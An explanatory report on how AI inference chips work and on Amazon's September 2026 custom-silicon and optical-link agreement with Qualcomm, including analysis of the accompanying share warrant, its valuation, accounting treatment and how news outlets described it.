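# Amazon's AI chip strategy after its September 2026 agreement with Qualcomm

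## What does an AI chip do, and who takes part in making one?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), buys many accelerators from Nvidia, the largest maker, and designs others itself under the name Trainium. On September 8, 2026, Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of customized chips for inference, the running of finished AI models (Qualcomm, 2026).

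### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, a cluster of chips sets the weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring the error and adjusting them, for weeks. Inference uses the fixed weights to answer requests, usually within seconds. The two jobs have mostly shared hardware. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that inference chips have tended to be smaller versions of training chips, which suits only half of the work.

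Inference on a language model has two stages. The model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Prefill also creates the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far, which the chip reads and adds to at each step of decode.

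A chip must move weights from memory to its arithmetic units to use them. During prefill, it fetches each weight once for the whole prompt and may use it in thousands of multiplications. During decode for one user, the same fetch yields only one token. *FengHuang*, a study of memory for inference, reports that decode in Qwen3, a family of open models, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill does. As a rule of thumb for common settings, arithmetic therefore limits prefill, and the speed of reading memory limits decode. However, *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that prefill depends more on memory when the prompt is very short or very long, and that decode depends more on arithmetic when the chip serves a great many users together.

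### The bandwidth rule

A simple ceiling on decode follows. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second. The bytes read per token are the weights the model uses for that token (the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter) plus the user's KV cache. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the reciprocal of the same rule, the minimum time per token, and leaves out the cache for short conversations.

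In a hypothetical example, a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip running it can read 5 terabytes (5,000 gigabytes) per second from memory. The chip must read all 50 gigabytes of parameters to generate each token, so a user gets at most 100 tokens per second. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise this limit, but storing each parameter in half a byte would double it to 200. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) does the same calculation for a 14-gigabyte model on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second, and gets about 145 tokens per second.

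The arithmetic units, meanwhile, are mostly idle. Each weight requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the invented model needs 100 billion operations per token. If the chip can do 2,000 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds while reading the weights takes 10, so the units are busy 0.5% of the time. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from Nvidia's research arm, finds similarly low utilization, 1% or less, when few users share the machine.

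Engineers can reduce how much a chip has to read for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token, so only those have to be read. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Engineers can also divide the weights among several chips, which adds the chips' bandwidths together, though some of the gain is lost. When Davies and colleagues modelled Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, going from 8 chips to 128 raised a single user's speed from 86 tokens per second to 776. That is nine times the speed from sixteen times as many chips, and much of the shortfall came from chips waiting for one another.

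### Many users at once

Data center operators batch requests from many users so that the chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for every user in the batch. Suppose the invented chip has 150 gigabytes of memory and each user's KV cache takes up 2.

| Users | Read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
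| 1 | 52 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 |
| 25 | 100 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 150 GB | 30 ms | 33 | 1,667 |

With fifty users, the chip produces seventeen times as many tokens as with one, but each user waits about three times as long for a token. Erdil's formula puts the best batch size at the point where arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Without KV caches, that would be 200 users, each still getting 100 tokens per second. But each user needs a separate cache, as *What is your GPU* from the Belgian research center imec notes. At fifty users, the memory is full. Longer conversations need larger caches. Davies and colleagues calculate that one user of Llama 405B with 64,000 tokens of context has a cache of almost 16 gigabytes. The caches of 32 such users take up 504 gigabytes, more than the model's weights.

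The batch size also affects the cost per token, because a chip costs about the same per hour whether it serves one user or fifty. Smaller batches give quicker answers but cost more per token. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), a public benchmark of inference hardware, compares the choice to that between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost their owners much the same but carry very different numbers of passengers. A chip therefore has no single speed, and a claim about tokens per second means little without the batch size, or at least the speed per user.

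### HBM and SRAM

Most large accelerators keep weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of the newest generation, HBM4, holds up to 64 gigabytes and delivers about 2 terabytes per second. Nvidia's Rubin processor has eight of these stacks. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) puts the contract price of the previous generation of HBM at about $15 per gigabyte, three times the price of the memory on ordinary graphics cards, and HBM's share of an accelerator's manufacturing cost at 35 to 45%.

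SRAM is memory on the processor itself. It is much faster than HBM but takes up much more silicon per byte. A chip from the company Groq has about 80 terabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth, sixteen times that of the invented chip above, but holds only 230 megabytes. The invented model would need 218 such chips just to hold its weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that, in practice, serving a model of 70 billion parameters takes around 576 of them in nine racks. Each user then gets about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times what Nvidia's H100 gives. *RPU* (2026), which describes another kind of inference chip, says that HBM systems "buy bandwidth via capacity" and that SRAM systems do the reverse. Adding HBM stacks for more bandwidth leaves spare capacity, while adding SRAM chips for more capacity leaves bandwidth that is hard to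 use.

So HBM suits large batches, long contexts and low prices, while SRAM suits customers who will pay for very fast decode. In modelling by Davies and colleagues, SRAM designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective when each user needed only modest speed, even with a small model and a short context. Davies and colleagues work for Nvidia, whose main products use HBM, but Google's Ma and Patterson are also doubtful of chips with SRAM alone. A buyer can use both, because one kind of chip can do prefill and pass the KV cache to another kind for decode. Amazon announced such a pairing in December 2026, with Trainium3 for prefill and an SRAM chip for decode. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, gives a peak speed of 2,200 tokens per second for one of Amazon's models on the pair, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone.

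### How a chip gets made

The work begins with architecture, where engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much SRAM, how many stacks of HBM and how many links to other chips. In logic design, engineers turn those decisions into an exact description of what every circuit does, written in a programming language for hardware. These two steps determine what the chip will be good at, so a large buyer that wants control will try to do them itself.

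In the next step, physical design, specialists turn the description into a layout. They place billions of transistors and route the wires among them so that signals arrive on time and no part overheats. They also add ready-made blocks that few companies can design well, such as the circuits that drive the links. A cloud company can do this work itself or hire a firm that does it for many customers.

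Then a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the layout onto silicon wafers. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips for both Nvidia and its would-be rivals. Neither Nvidia nor Marvell, an American firm that helps other companies with their chips, owns a foundry. Next, packaging joins the finished processor to its HBM on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does much of this work, using a method called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) described packaging as a tighter bottleneck than wafer production, with Nvidia holding about 60% of the CoWoS supply. A company that designs its own accelerator avoids Nvidia's prices but still has to wait for the same manufacturing capacity. Finally, contract manufacturers test the packages, mount them on boards with power and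 cooling, and build the boards into racks.

A merchant chip is one that its maker sells to any buyer, as Nvidia does. Custom silicon is a chip made to one buyer's requirements, which makes financial sense when that buyer has enough similar work for it to justify the one-time engineering cost. A design partner is a company that does part of the engineering or purchasing for another company's chip. Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, lists what such a partner can offer, including link circuits, processor cores, advanced packaging and custom HBM. For Google's current accelerator, Google is the architect, Broadcom and MediaTek are design partners, and TSMC is the foundry.

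A "design partner" can do many different jobs. *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* (Bajarin, 2026) sorts the suppliers into five kinds of business, ranging from firms that handle computing, networking and packaging together to firms that carry out a layout and see it through manufacturing. Their margins range from the teens to the mid-50s in percent. The phrase "customized silicon" in Qualcomm's announcement doesn't specify who designs the architecture, so it is unclear how much of the value Qualcomm keeps.

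### Links, software and Nvidia's position

Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model must swap partial results several times in every layer, for every token. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer. With 100 layers and 10 microseconds per exchange, that adds 3 milliseconds per token to the 10 milliseconds of reading in the example above. Each link starts and ends in a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), a circuit that combines many slow signals inside the chip into one fast stream and separates them again at the other end. At 200 gigabits per second, copper cable with signal-cleaning chips in it reaches a little over 3 meters, according to figures in Converge Digest's *Marvell Debuts 1.6T PAM4 DSP for Active Electrical Cables*. That is long enough to connect chips within a rack or to the next one. Operators use optical links for longer distances. A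 plug-in module turns the electrical signal into laser light and back, and inside it an optical DSP (digital signal processor) restores the timing of the blurred signal and corrects errors. Eight lanes of 200 gigabits make 1.6 terabits per second, the speed of the modules that Electronic Design's *3-nm Optical DSP Meets AI's Need for Speed in Data Centers* (2025) describes. That is 200 gigabytes per second, one twenty-fifth of the example chip's memory bandwidth. Amazon's agreement with Qualcomm covers optical links of this speed as well as processors, according to Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS*.

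Tom's Hardware estimated that Nvidia had about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, and the chips themselves explain only part of that share. Programmers control Nvidia's processors through CUDA, its collection of compilers, libraries and tools, and other people have spent years writing software that depends on it. Patel and Singh report that AMD's MI300X chip was rated at 1,307 trillion operations per second, well above Nvidia's H100, but reached about 620 in independent tests and was slower than the H100 because AMD's software was immature. But by October 2025, Chen and colleagues found AMD ahead on some workloads and Nvidia on others, and ran into far fewer software faults than at the end of 2024. Nvidia also sells whole systems, such as a rack in which its NVLink connections join 72 processors, along with the software that divides prefill and decode among them. To replace all this,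 a rival needs a chip, a network and software that work together. A company that runs a few models on hundreds of thousands of chips can afford to write that software for itself, but a customer who rents eight chips for a month seldom can.

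## What did Amazon and Qualcomm agree in September 2026?

The agreement dates from September 3, 2026. Qualcomm made it public on September 8 in a press release and a Form 8-K, the report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a significant event. The press release describes the engineering work and covers chips, optical links and cloud services. The financial terms are in the filing rather than the release. According to Futurum's summary, Qualcomm issued Amazon a warrant that becomes usable in stages and gives it the right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until September 3, 2036.

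### Chips, optical links and cloud services

The agreement mainly covers silicon for inference. Qualcomm announced "a multi-generation collaboration with Amazon to enable customized silicon at scale" but did not say how many generations. News outlets mostly shortened this to custom chips, as in Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026). Qualcomm's word, "customized", is broader and could mean either a chip designed from scratch for Amazon or an existing Qualcomm product with changes that Amazon requested.

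Qualcomm has not named a product for Amazon. *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* (Lilly, 2026) refers to "custom AI accelerators", a term that Qualcomm did not use in the release. Inference servers also need ordinary processors, which Qualcomm sells too. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta has agreed to buy several future versions of Qualcomm's Dragonfly C1000, a central processor for AI servers whose most advanced versions will have more than 250 cores.

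Qualcomm was firmer about the optical technology than about the chips. It stated that its technology "will support high-bandwidth interconnects within Amazon data center networks", but on chips it wrote only of working together. Qualcomm is contributing SerDes and optical DSP technology, the circuits at each end of a link, and did not promise complete optical modules in the release. The current range goes up to 1.6 terabits per second, and the companies also plan to work on later generations. Qualcomm is fairly new to this business. According to Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon*, it paid $2.4 billion in 2025 for AlphaWave, whose chief executive, Tony Pialis, now runs Qualcomm's data center chip division.

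Qualcomm also plans to buy more computing from AWS. It intends to use AWS systems for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to write, lay out and check a chip design before a foundry makes the chip. These systems include Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. Qualcomm hopes to shorten its design cycles, but has not published how much it expects to spend or save.

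Amazon's contribution to the release is a short quotation from Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president at AWS. Kalyanaraman said the joint work would give customers "more performant, efficient, and cost-effective infrastructure", but did not mention any chip, date or quantity.

### What is settled and what is open

| Part of the deal | Agreed or announced | Optional | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
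| Inference chips | Joint work on several generations | How many chips Amazon buys | Product, architecture, manufacturing process, volumes, first delivery |
| Optical links | Joint work on links of up to 1.6 terabits per second, and on later generations | How much equipment Amazon buys | Products, volumes, dates |
| Warrant | Qualcomm has issued it, at a fixed price and with an end date | Whether Amazon uses the part that vests | Amazon's plans for the shares |
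| Cloud services | Qualcomm plans to use more of AWS for chip design | How much Qualcomm spends | Amount and period |

Of the missing details, the architecture and manufacturing process matter most for judging the chip. The architecture determines whether it would suit prefill, decode or neither. The manufacturing process, or node, affects speed and power use and determines which of the foundry's production lines Qualcomm has to compete for.

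No one can calculate the number of chips from the dollar figure either. If all $60 billion went to chips, it would buy six million at a hypothetical price of $10,000 each, or two million at $30,000, but an unknown share would go to optical products.

Neither company has announced exclusive rights. Qualcomm also supplies Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon has its own Trainium chips, so a general promise to work only with each other is implausible. A narrower promise is quite possible, such as one that gives Amazon sole use of a particular design but lets Qualcomm sell other chips based on the same technology.

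The date of first delivery is hard to guess because the work may have begun well before September. In its results for the March quarter, Qualcomm said that a custom silicon project with "a leading hyperscaler", an operator of very large data centers, was on track. In June it told investors to expect revenue from two such customers before the end of 2026, according to KSL's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon*, an early version of the Reuters story. Qualcomm has not identified either customer. If Amazon is one of them, its first chip was close to finished when the companies signed, since designing and manufacturing an advanced processor takes more than four months. Kalyanaraman's remark that the deal builds on "a strong foundation of partnership" could equally refer to earlier chip work or only to Qualcomm's renting of AWS servers.

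### What the $60 billion measures

Amazon's warrant vests, or becomes usable, in stages as Amazon pays for Qualcomm products, and it vests in full when those payments reach $60 billion. The companies have disclosed nothing that obliges Amazon to reach that figure or to buy any minimum amount. If Amazon stopped at $10 billion, it would give up the shares that depend on later purchases but, under the published terms, would owe Qualcomm nothing more.

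Amazon can still take on obligations as the deal proceeds. Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the warrant, writes that vesting depends on "certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders, and actual purchases by Amazon". A purchase order normally binds the buyer to a particular batch, so Amazon would commit itself one order at a time. Under Sidley's wording, some shares can also vest before Amazon has paid for the chips. Some of the contracts may not exist yet, since KSL's version of the story ties the warrant to business agreements the companies make over the coming decade.

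The $60 billion does not appear to be a limit on Amazon's spending either. Nothing in the disclosed terms stops Amazon from buying more chips from Qualcomm, but it would earn no further shares under this warrant.

The sum averages $6 billion a year over ten years. Qualcomm's total revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, was $43.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. Qualcomm's goal for fiscal 2027 is $5 billion in data center revenue from all customers. Amazon's purchases would therefore have to start well below the $6 billion average and end well above it.

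If Amazon spent $1 billion in the first year and 37% more each year after that, its spending would total $60 billion over ten years, including $17 billion in the tenth year. For comparison, Qualcomm's target for data center chip sales to all customers in 2029 is $15 billion. More than half of Amazon's spending would come in the last three years, for chips that probably have not been designed yet. Amazon would have to choose Qualcomm again for each new generation, and it can compare each one with Trainium and whatever Nvidia is selling by then.

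### How the news outlets described it

Lilly wrote that Amazon "commits up to $60 billion in hardware purchases through 2036". Taken literally, that is hardly a commitment, because a buyer who promises to spend up to an amount, with no minimum, can keep the promise by spending nothing. But most readers will remember "commits" and "$60 billion". Futurum's headline gives the same impression by calling the whole agreement a $60 billion deal.

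*Qualcomm signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS* (Hale, 2026) uses a figure fifteen times smaller for the same agreement. The $4 billion is what Amazon would pay Qualcomm if it used the entire warrant to buy 25 million shares at $161.26 each, which comes to $4.03 billion. It is not the price of any chips or Amazon's profit on the shares, which depends on how far Qualcomm's share price rises above $161.26.

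Reuters changed its account during the day. The early version, carried by KSL, said Amazon could take a stake of roughly $4 billion in Qualcomm "in exchange for $60 billion in business", as though the companies had already swapped one for the other. The fuller version corrected this by saying Amazon "could buy up to $60 billion" of chips and related products, but that wording makes the sum sound like a limit on what Qualcomm will sell. In November, *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater* (Prior, 2026) gave the same impression by describing the agreement as "allowing" Amazon to make the purchases.

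Other outlets' wording was closer to the filing. *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes shares "vesting against up to $60B of chip purchases", and CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking* refers to "purchasing milestones". SentiSense's *Qualcomm gives Amazon a $4 billion warrant*, a machine-written summary for investors, describes the arrangement most plainly, as "an option, not an order".

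### The share price

Qualcomm's shares rose more than 7% in early trading on September 8, according to KSL's version of the Reuters story. The fuller version of the story put the gain at more than 3%, and SentiSense put it at roughly 3% to 4% for the day. The shares probably closed in that range, after losing about half of their early gain.

The 3% rise added roughly $5 billion to Qualcomm's value, a modest amount. Qualcomm had 1.07 billion shares in early November, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026, and they would be worth about $173 billion at the warrant's price of $161.26. One day's price can't show why the rise was modest. Investors may have doubted that Amazon would ever spend the full $60 billion. They may also have already expected a similar deal, given what Qualcomm had told them in June about its custom-chip customers and its target for 2029.

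Qualcomm had reasons to want the announcement whatever its terms. It was about to lose its modem business with Apple, and weak smartphone demand had hurt its shares, which were down about 1% for the year before the news. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, told Reuters that this was "exactly the kind of development that Qualcomm needed" to persuade investors that its data center ambitions were realistic. He also thought the combination of processors and optical links showed a range of technology that few others could offer. The deal supports his view of Qualcomm's range, but it is weaker evidence of future sales because it has no disclosed minimum.

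### What Qualcomm has said since

Qualcomm reported its results for the September quarter on November 4. Revenue from phone chips fell 26% to $5.14 billion, and Prior reports that its forecasts for fiscal 2027 assume no chip sales to Apple. Qualcomm forecast data center revenue of more than $650 million for the December quarter, above the $539 million analysts expected. It also kept its data center goal of $5 billion for the full fiscal year, as EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) confirms. The shares still fell more than 6% in late trading.

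If the December quarter brings in $650 million, the other three quarters must average about $1.45 billion, more than twice as much, for Qualcomm to reach its goal. Qualcomm evidently expects large deliveries to begin during 2027. These figures combine all its data center customers, so they don't show whether Amazon has placed any orders or how large they are.

On the call with analysts, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said the company had recently made a deal to supply optical connectivity chips to a global hyperscaler he did not name. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the remark without linking it to Amazon. The customer seems more likely to be another company. Amazon fits the description, but its optical agreement had been public for two months, so Amon would have had little reason to withhold the name.

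Amon also told the analysts, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue", and said that Qualcomm would probably be doing better with more supply. Purchases under the agreement with Amazon can grow only as fast as Qualcomm can obtain wafers, packaging and memory, for which it competes with much larger buyers of AI chips. The prices of all three are also rising, which Prior says is why the chip division's pretax margin fell from 29% to 24% in a year. Akash Palkhiwala, the chief financial officer, expects Qualcomm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to recover to between 48% and 50% by the March quarter.

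In its annual report, Qualcomm says its expectations may turn out wrong on several subjects, including "vertical integration by our customers", meaning customers starting to make what they used to buy. This wording is part of a standard legal caution, and the obvious case is Apple, which is replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. But it could also apply to Amazon, which was designing its own AI chips long before it signed with Qualcomm and, under the disclosed terms, is free to return to its own designs for any generation.

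## How does the share warrant work, and what is it worth to Amazon?

The warrant lets Amazon buy Qualcomm shares at a fixed price of $161.26. Amazon gains the difference on each share if the market price is higher, and can leave the warrant unused and lose nothing if it is lower.

### The terms

The full 25 million shares equal 2.3% of Qualcomm's stock. Purchases of Qualcomm's server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services count toward vesting, according to TMTPost's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, a Chinese summary of the Form 8-K.

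The first 3.75 million shares, 15% of the total, vested on the day Qualcomm issued the warrant, in return for initial purchase commitments from Amazon. Neither company has announced the size of those commitments. If shares vested evenly with spending, 15% of them would correspond to $9 billion in purchases. The initial commitments are probably much smaller, since Qualcomm expects only $5 billion of data center revenue from all its customers in fiscal 2027, so the first block looks more like a reward for signing than a return proportional to spending.

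Because the list includes manufacturing services, payments can count toward the $60 billion even when Amazon has designed a chip itself and Qualcomm only manages its production. Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's chief financial officer, described the commercial side of the deal as "multi-generational, multi-product manufacturing for Amazon", according to Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal* (2026). If Qualcomm also buys the memory for such a chip and bills Amazon for it, that money presumably counts too. Amazon would then reach the threshold sooner, but Qualcomm would keep little of the extra revenue.

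Until Amazon exercises the warrant, it has none of the rights of a Qualcomm shareholder, including votes and dividends. Once it has the shares, it can sell them. Quartr's *Qualcomm (QCOM) Q4 2025 earnings summary* lists a later filing in which Qualcomm registered up to 25 million shares for resale, with none of the proceeds going to Qualcomm. The filing means Amazon need not remain a shareholder for long, but it is not a sign that Amazon wants to sell, because companies often register shares for investors who have no immediate plan to do so.

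### Exercising without cash

Amazon can use the warrant in the ordinary way, by paying $161.26 for each share. TMTPost notes that the terms also allow a cashless exercise, in which Amazon pays nothing and receives fewer shares:

shares received = shares exercised × (market price − $161.26) ÷ market price.

If the whole warrant had vested and Qualcomm's shares had doubled to $322.52, Amazon would gain $4.03 billion from either a cash or a cashless exercise. It could pay $4.03 billion in cash for 25 million shares worth $8.06 billion, or pay no cash and receive 12.5 million shares worth $4.03 billion.

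The choice matters more to Qualcomm. A cash exercise would bring it $4.03 billion, which it could use to buy back half of the new shares. A cashless exercise would bring in no money, but Qualcomm would issue only half as many shares, diluting its other shareholders by about 1% instead of 2%.

### What Amazon would gain

The $4 billion in the headlines is what Amazon would pay to exercise the whole warrant. Stanciuc calls the shares "a $4B position", which readers could easily take to mean a gift of that size. Amazon would gain $4 billion only if Qualcomm's share price doubled and every share vested.

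| Qualcomm's share price | Change from $161.26 | Gain on the 3.75 million shares already vested | Gain on all 25 million | Gain on all 25 million as a share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125.00 | −22% | none | none | 0% |
| $177.21 | +10% | $60 million | $0.40 billion | 0.7% |
| $241.89 | +50% | $302 million | $2.02 billion | 3.4% |
| $322.52 | +100% | $605 million | $4.03 billion | 6.7% |
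| $483.78 | +200% | $1.21 billion | $8.06 billion | 13.4% |

The first row is plausible. Qualcomm's annual report values the shares not held by insiders at $134.0 billion as of March 27, 2026, or roughly $125 a share.

The last column shows the warrant's value as a rebate on Amazon's purchases. A rebate of 0.7% would hardly affect a choice between suppliers, but 6.7% might. Both figures assume that Amazon spends the full $60 billion. The percentage would be higher if Amazon spent less, because 3.75 million shares vested at the start. If the other 21.25 million vest evenly with spending and Amazon stops at $10 billion, it will have about 7.3 million shares. At twice the exercise price, its gain would be $1.18 billion, or 11.8% of what it spent.

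How large the rebate is relative to Qualcomm's profit depends on its gross margin. At a margin of 20%, sales of $60 billion would leave $12 billion after the cost of making the products, and a $4.03 billion gain for Amazon would equal a third of that. At 50%, it would equal about an eighth. Qualcomm's shareholders would bear the cost through dilution, but in a period when their own shares had doubled. That is perhaps why a company building a new business would accept it.

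### Why a ten-year right is worth more than its immediate gain

The warrant would be valuable even if Qualcomm's shares traded at exactly $161.26, when Amazon would gain nothing by exercising it that day. Suppose the price is equally likely to have risen or fallen by $80 by 2036. Amazon would gain $80 a share if the price rose and would leave the warrant unused if it fell, so its average gain would be $40 a share, or $1 billion on 25 million shares. Someone who owned the shares would gain nothing on average, because the possible loss would cancel the possible profit.

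A longer period allows larger share price moves in both directions, but only the upward ones affect the holder of a warrant. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, gives a value of about $63 a share, assuming a share price of $161.26, annual volatility of 35%, an interest rate of 4% and a dividend yield of 2%. That makes the whole warrant worth $1.6 billion, or 2.6% of $60 billion. The total falls to about $1.25 billion if volatility is 25% and rises to $1.9 billion if it is 45%.

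These estimates assume that every share vests, so they are too high for a warrant that is still mostly unvested. The 3.75 million shares Amazon already has a right to buy would be worth about $240 million on the same assumptions. Whether the rest vest depends on Amazon's own decisions, which gives it an advantage the formula leaves out. Amazon can place more orders to vest more shares if Qualcomm's stock has tripled by 2033, and it gives up very little by buying elsewhere if the stock has slumped.

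Amazon also has a reason to delay exercising the warrant. Exercising early captures the gain so far but gives up protection against a later fall in the share price. The main drawback of waiting is that Amazon misses any dividends paid in the meantime.

### How the warrant affects Qualcomm's revenue

Under American accounting rules, a company that pays its customer must normally subtract the payment from revenue, unless the customer provides something separate in return. The rule covers shares as well as cash. Otherwise, a company could raise its reported sales by charging a high price and returning part of it in stock.

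If the estimated $1.6 billion is spread over $60 billion of purchases, Qualcomm would subtract about $26 million for every $1 billion of products Amazon bought and report $974 million in revenue. Its manufacturing costs would not change, so the whole $26 million would come out of its profit.

However, the deduction does not change with the share price. When the rules class a warrant as equity, the seller normally estimates its value on the day it is granted and keeps using that estimate. If Qualcomm's shares double, Amazon's rebate is worth 6.7% of its purchases, but Qualcomm still deducts only 2.6%. Qualcomm's other shareholders bear the difference through dilution, and it never appears in revenue. If the shares fall and stay down, the warrant is worth nothing to Amazon, but Qualcomm still deducts 2.6%.

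Many investors also look at adjusted figures, which leave out certain items. EconoTimes reports that Qualcomm's revenue for the September quarter was $10.322 billion under the accounting rules and $10.442 billion on an adjusted basis, but doesn't explain the $120 million gap. The warrant is an unlikely cause. A deduction for it would create a gap if Qualcomm left that deduction out of the adjusted figure, but Palkhiwala said in September that revenue from Amazon would start in the December quarter, so Qualcomm would have had few sales to Amazon, if any, from which to deduct it.

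### Google's warrant from Marvell and OpenAI's from AMD

Amazon's warrant came a few weeks after Marvell made a similar custom-chip deal with Google. *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that Google may buy a stake in Marvell of up to $12.2 billion, about three times the $4 billion the article gives for Amazon's warrant. Since the $4 billion is what Amazon would pay to exercise its warrant, the $12.2 billion is probably also what Google would pay for its shares. In that case, Google's gain would depend on how far Marvell's shares rise.

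AMD's October 2025 warrant to OpenAI is far more generous. AMD agreed to supply accelerators that would draw six gigawatts in total, and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. The shares vest in stages as OpenAI buys and installs the chips. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions.

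The warrants differ in value mainly because of their exercise prices. At one cent, nearly all of a vested share's market value is a gain, even if the stock hasn't risen since the deal. If Qualcomm had set the same price, Amazon's 25 million shares would have been worth $4.03 billion with the stock at $161.26, and the headlines would have been right. OpenAI's 160 million AMD shares would be worth $96 billion at $600 each. But AMD's price targets protect its shareholders in a way that Qualcomm's purchase thresholds do not, because OpenAI can't collect the last shares unless the other shareholders have done very well.

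### Amazon's earlier warrants

Amazon was asking suppliers for warrants long before the AI chip boom. In 2016, two cargo airlines that flew its packages, Atlas Air and Air Transport Services Group, each gave Amazon the right to buy about a fifth of their shares. Before going public in 2024, Astera Labs, which makes chips that link processors inside servers, granted Amazon warrants tied to purchases.

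Blarkad's *AMAZON COM INC* summarizes the shareholdings Amazon reported for September 2024. The changes in value it lists imply stakes of about $207 million in Air Transport Services Group, $16 million in Marvell and $15 million in Astera Labs. Amazon may not have acquired all of these through warrants. The two chip stakes were far too small to give Amazon influence over its suppliers.

The most instructive case is Plug Power, which makes hydrogen fuel cells for forklifts. In 2017, it gave Amazon a warrant for up to 55.3 million shares, which would vest as Amazon spent up to $600 million. As with Qualcomm's warrant, a first block vested at signing. Amazon could buy about 35 million of the shares at $1.19 each, and by the end of 2020 they traded at about $34. Amazon's gain on those shares alone was over $1.1 billion, nearly twice the $600 million it had to spend to earn the whole warrant.

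The accounting rule can make reported revenue negative, as it did at Plug Power. At the end of 2020, the company waived the remaining conditions and let the last shares vest at once. The resulting deduction exceeded its sales, and it initially reported revenue of about minus $316 million for the quarter. Qualcomm is unlikely to see anything so extreme, because the estimated value of its warrant is a few percent of the purchases that would earn it. A 28-fold rise in the share price is also much less plausible for a company already worth more than $100 billion.

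### Are such deals circular?

Rooprai reports that some investors are uneasy about how closely these arrangements tie AI companies' finances together. In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The standard example became Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was meant to fill data centers with Nvidia's systems. Critics worry that such sales make demand look stronger than it is, and that one company's trouble would quickly spread to the others.

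AMD's warrant fits this description in part. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned in 2025, and it could sell vested AMD shares to help pay for the next batch of AMD chips. Amazon, by contrast, has plenty of cash, and Qualcomm gives it no money to spend on chips. Qualcomm does plan to pay for more AWS services for chip design, but a chip designer's cloud bill is unlikely to come near $6 billion a year, the average needed to reach the threshold.

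Stanciuc makes a simpler criticism, that Amazon is "being paid in equity to become a customer". That fairly describes the first 3.75 million shares, which vested before Qualcomm had recorded any revenue from the deal. It describes the remaining shares less well, because Amazon has to keep buying to earn them. Palkhiwala said on September 8 that Qualcomm was "already in production" for Amazon, so at least some of the demand is for actual products.

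Amazon also has little reason to order chips it doesn't need just to earn these shares. If the remaining 21.25 million vest evenly over $60 billion of spending, each $1 billion earns about 354,000 shares. If Qualcomm's stock trades at twice the exercise price, the gain on those shares is $57 million, far less than Amazon would lose by spending $1 billion on useless hardware. But if Amazon wanted the chips anyway and Qualcomm's offer cost 4% more than a rival's, the warrant could lead it to choose Qualcomm. Qualcomm's sales to Amazon may then partly reflect the warrant, even though Amazon's total demand for chips is real.

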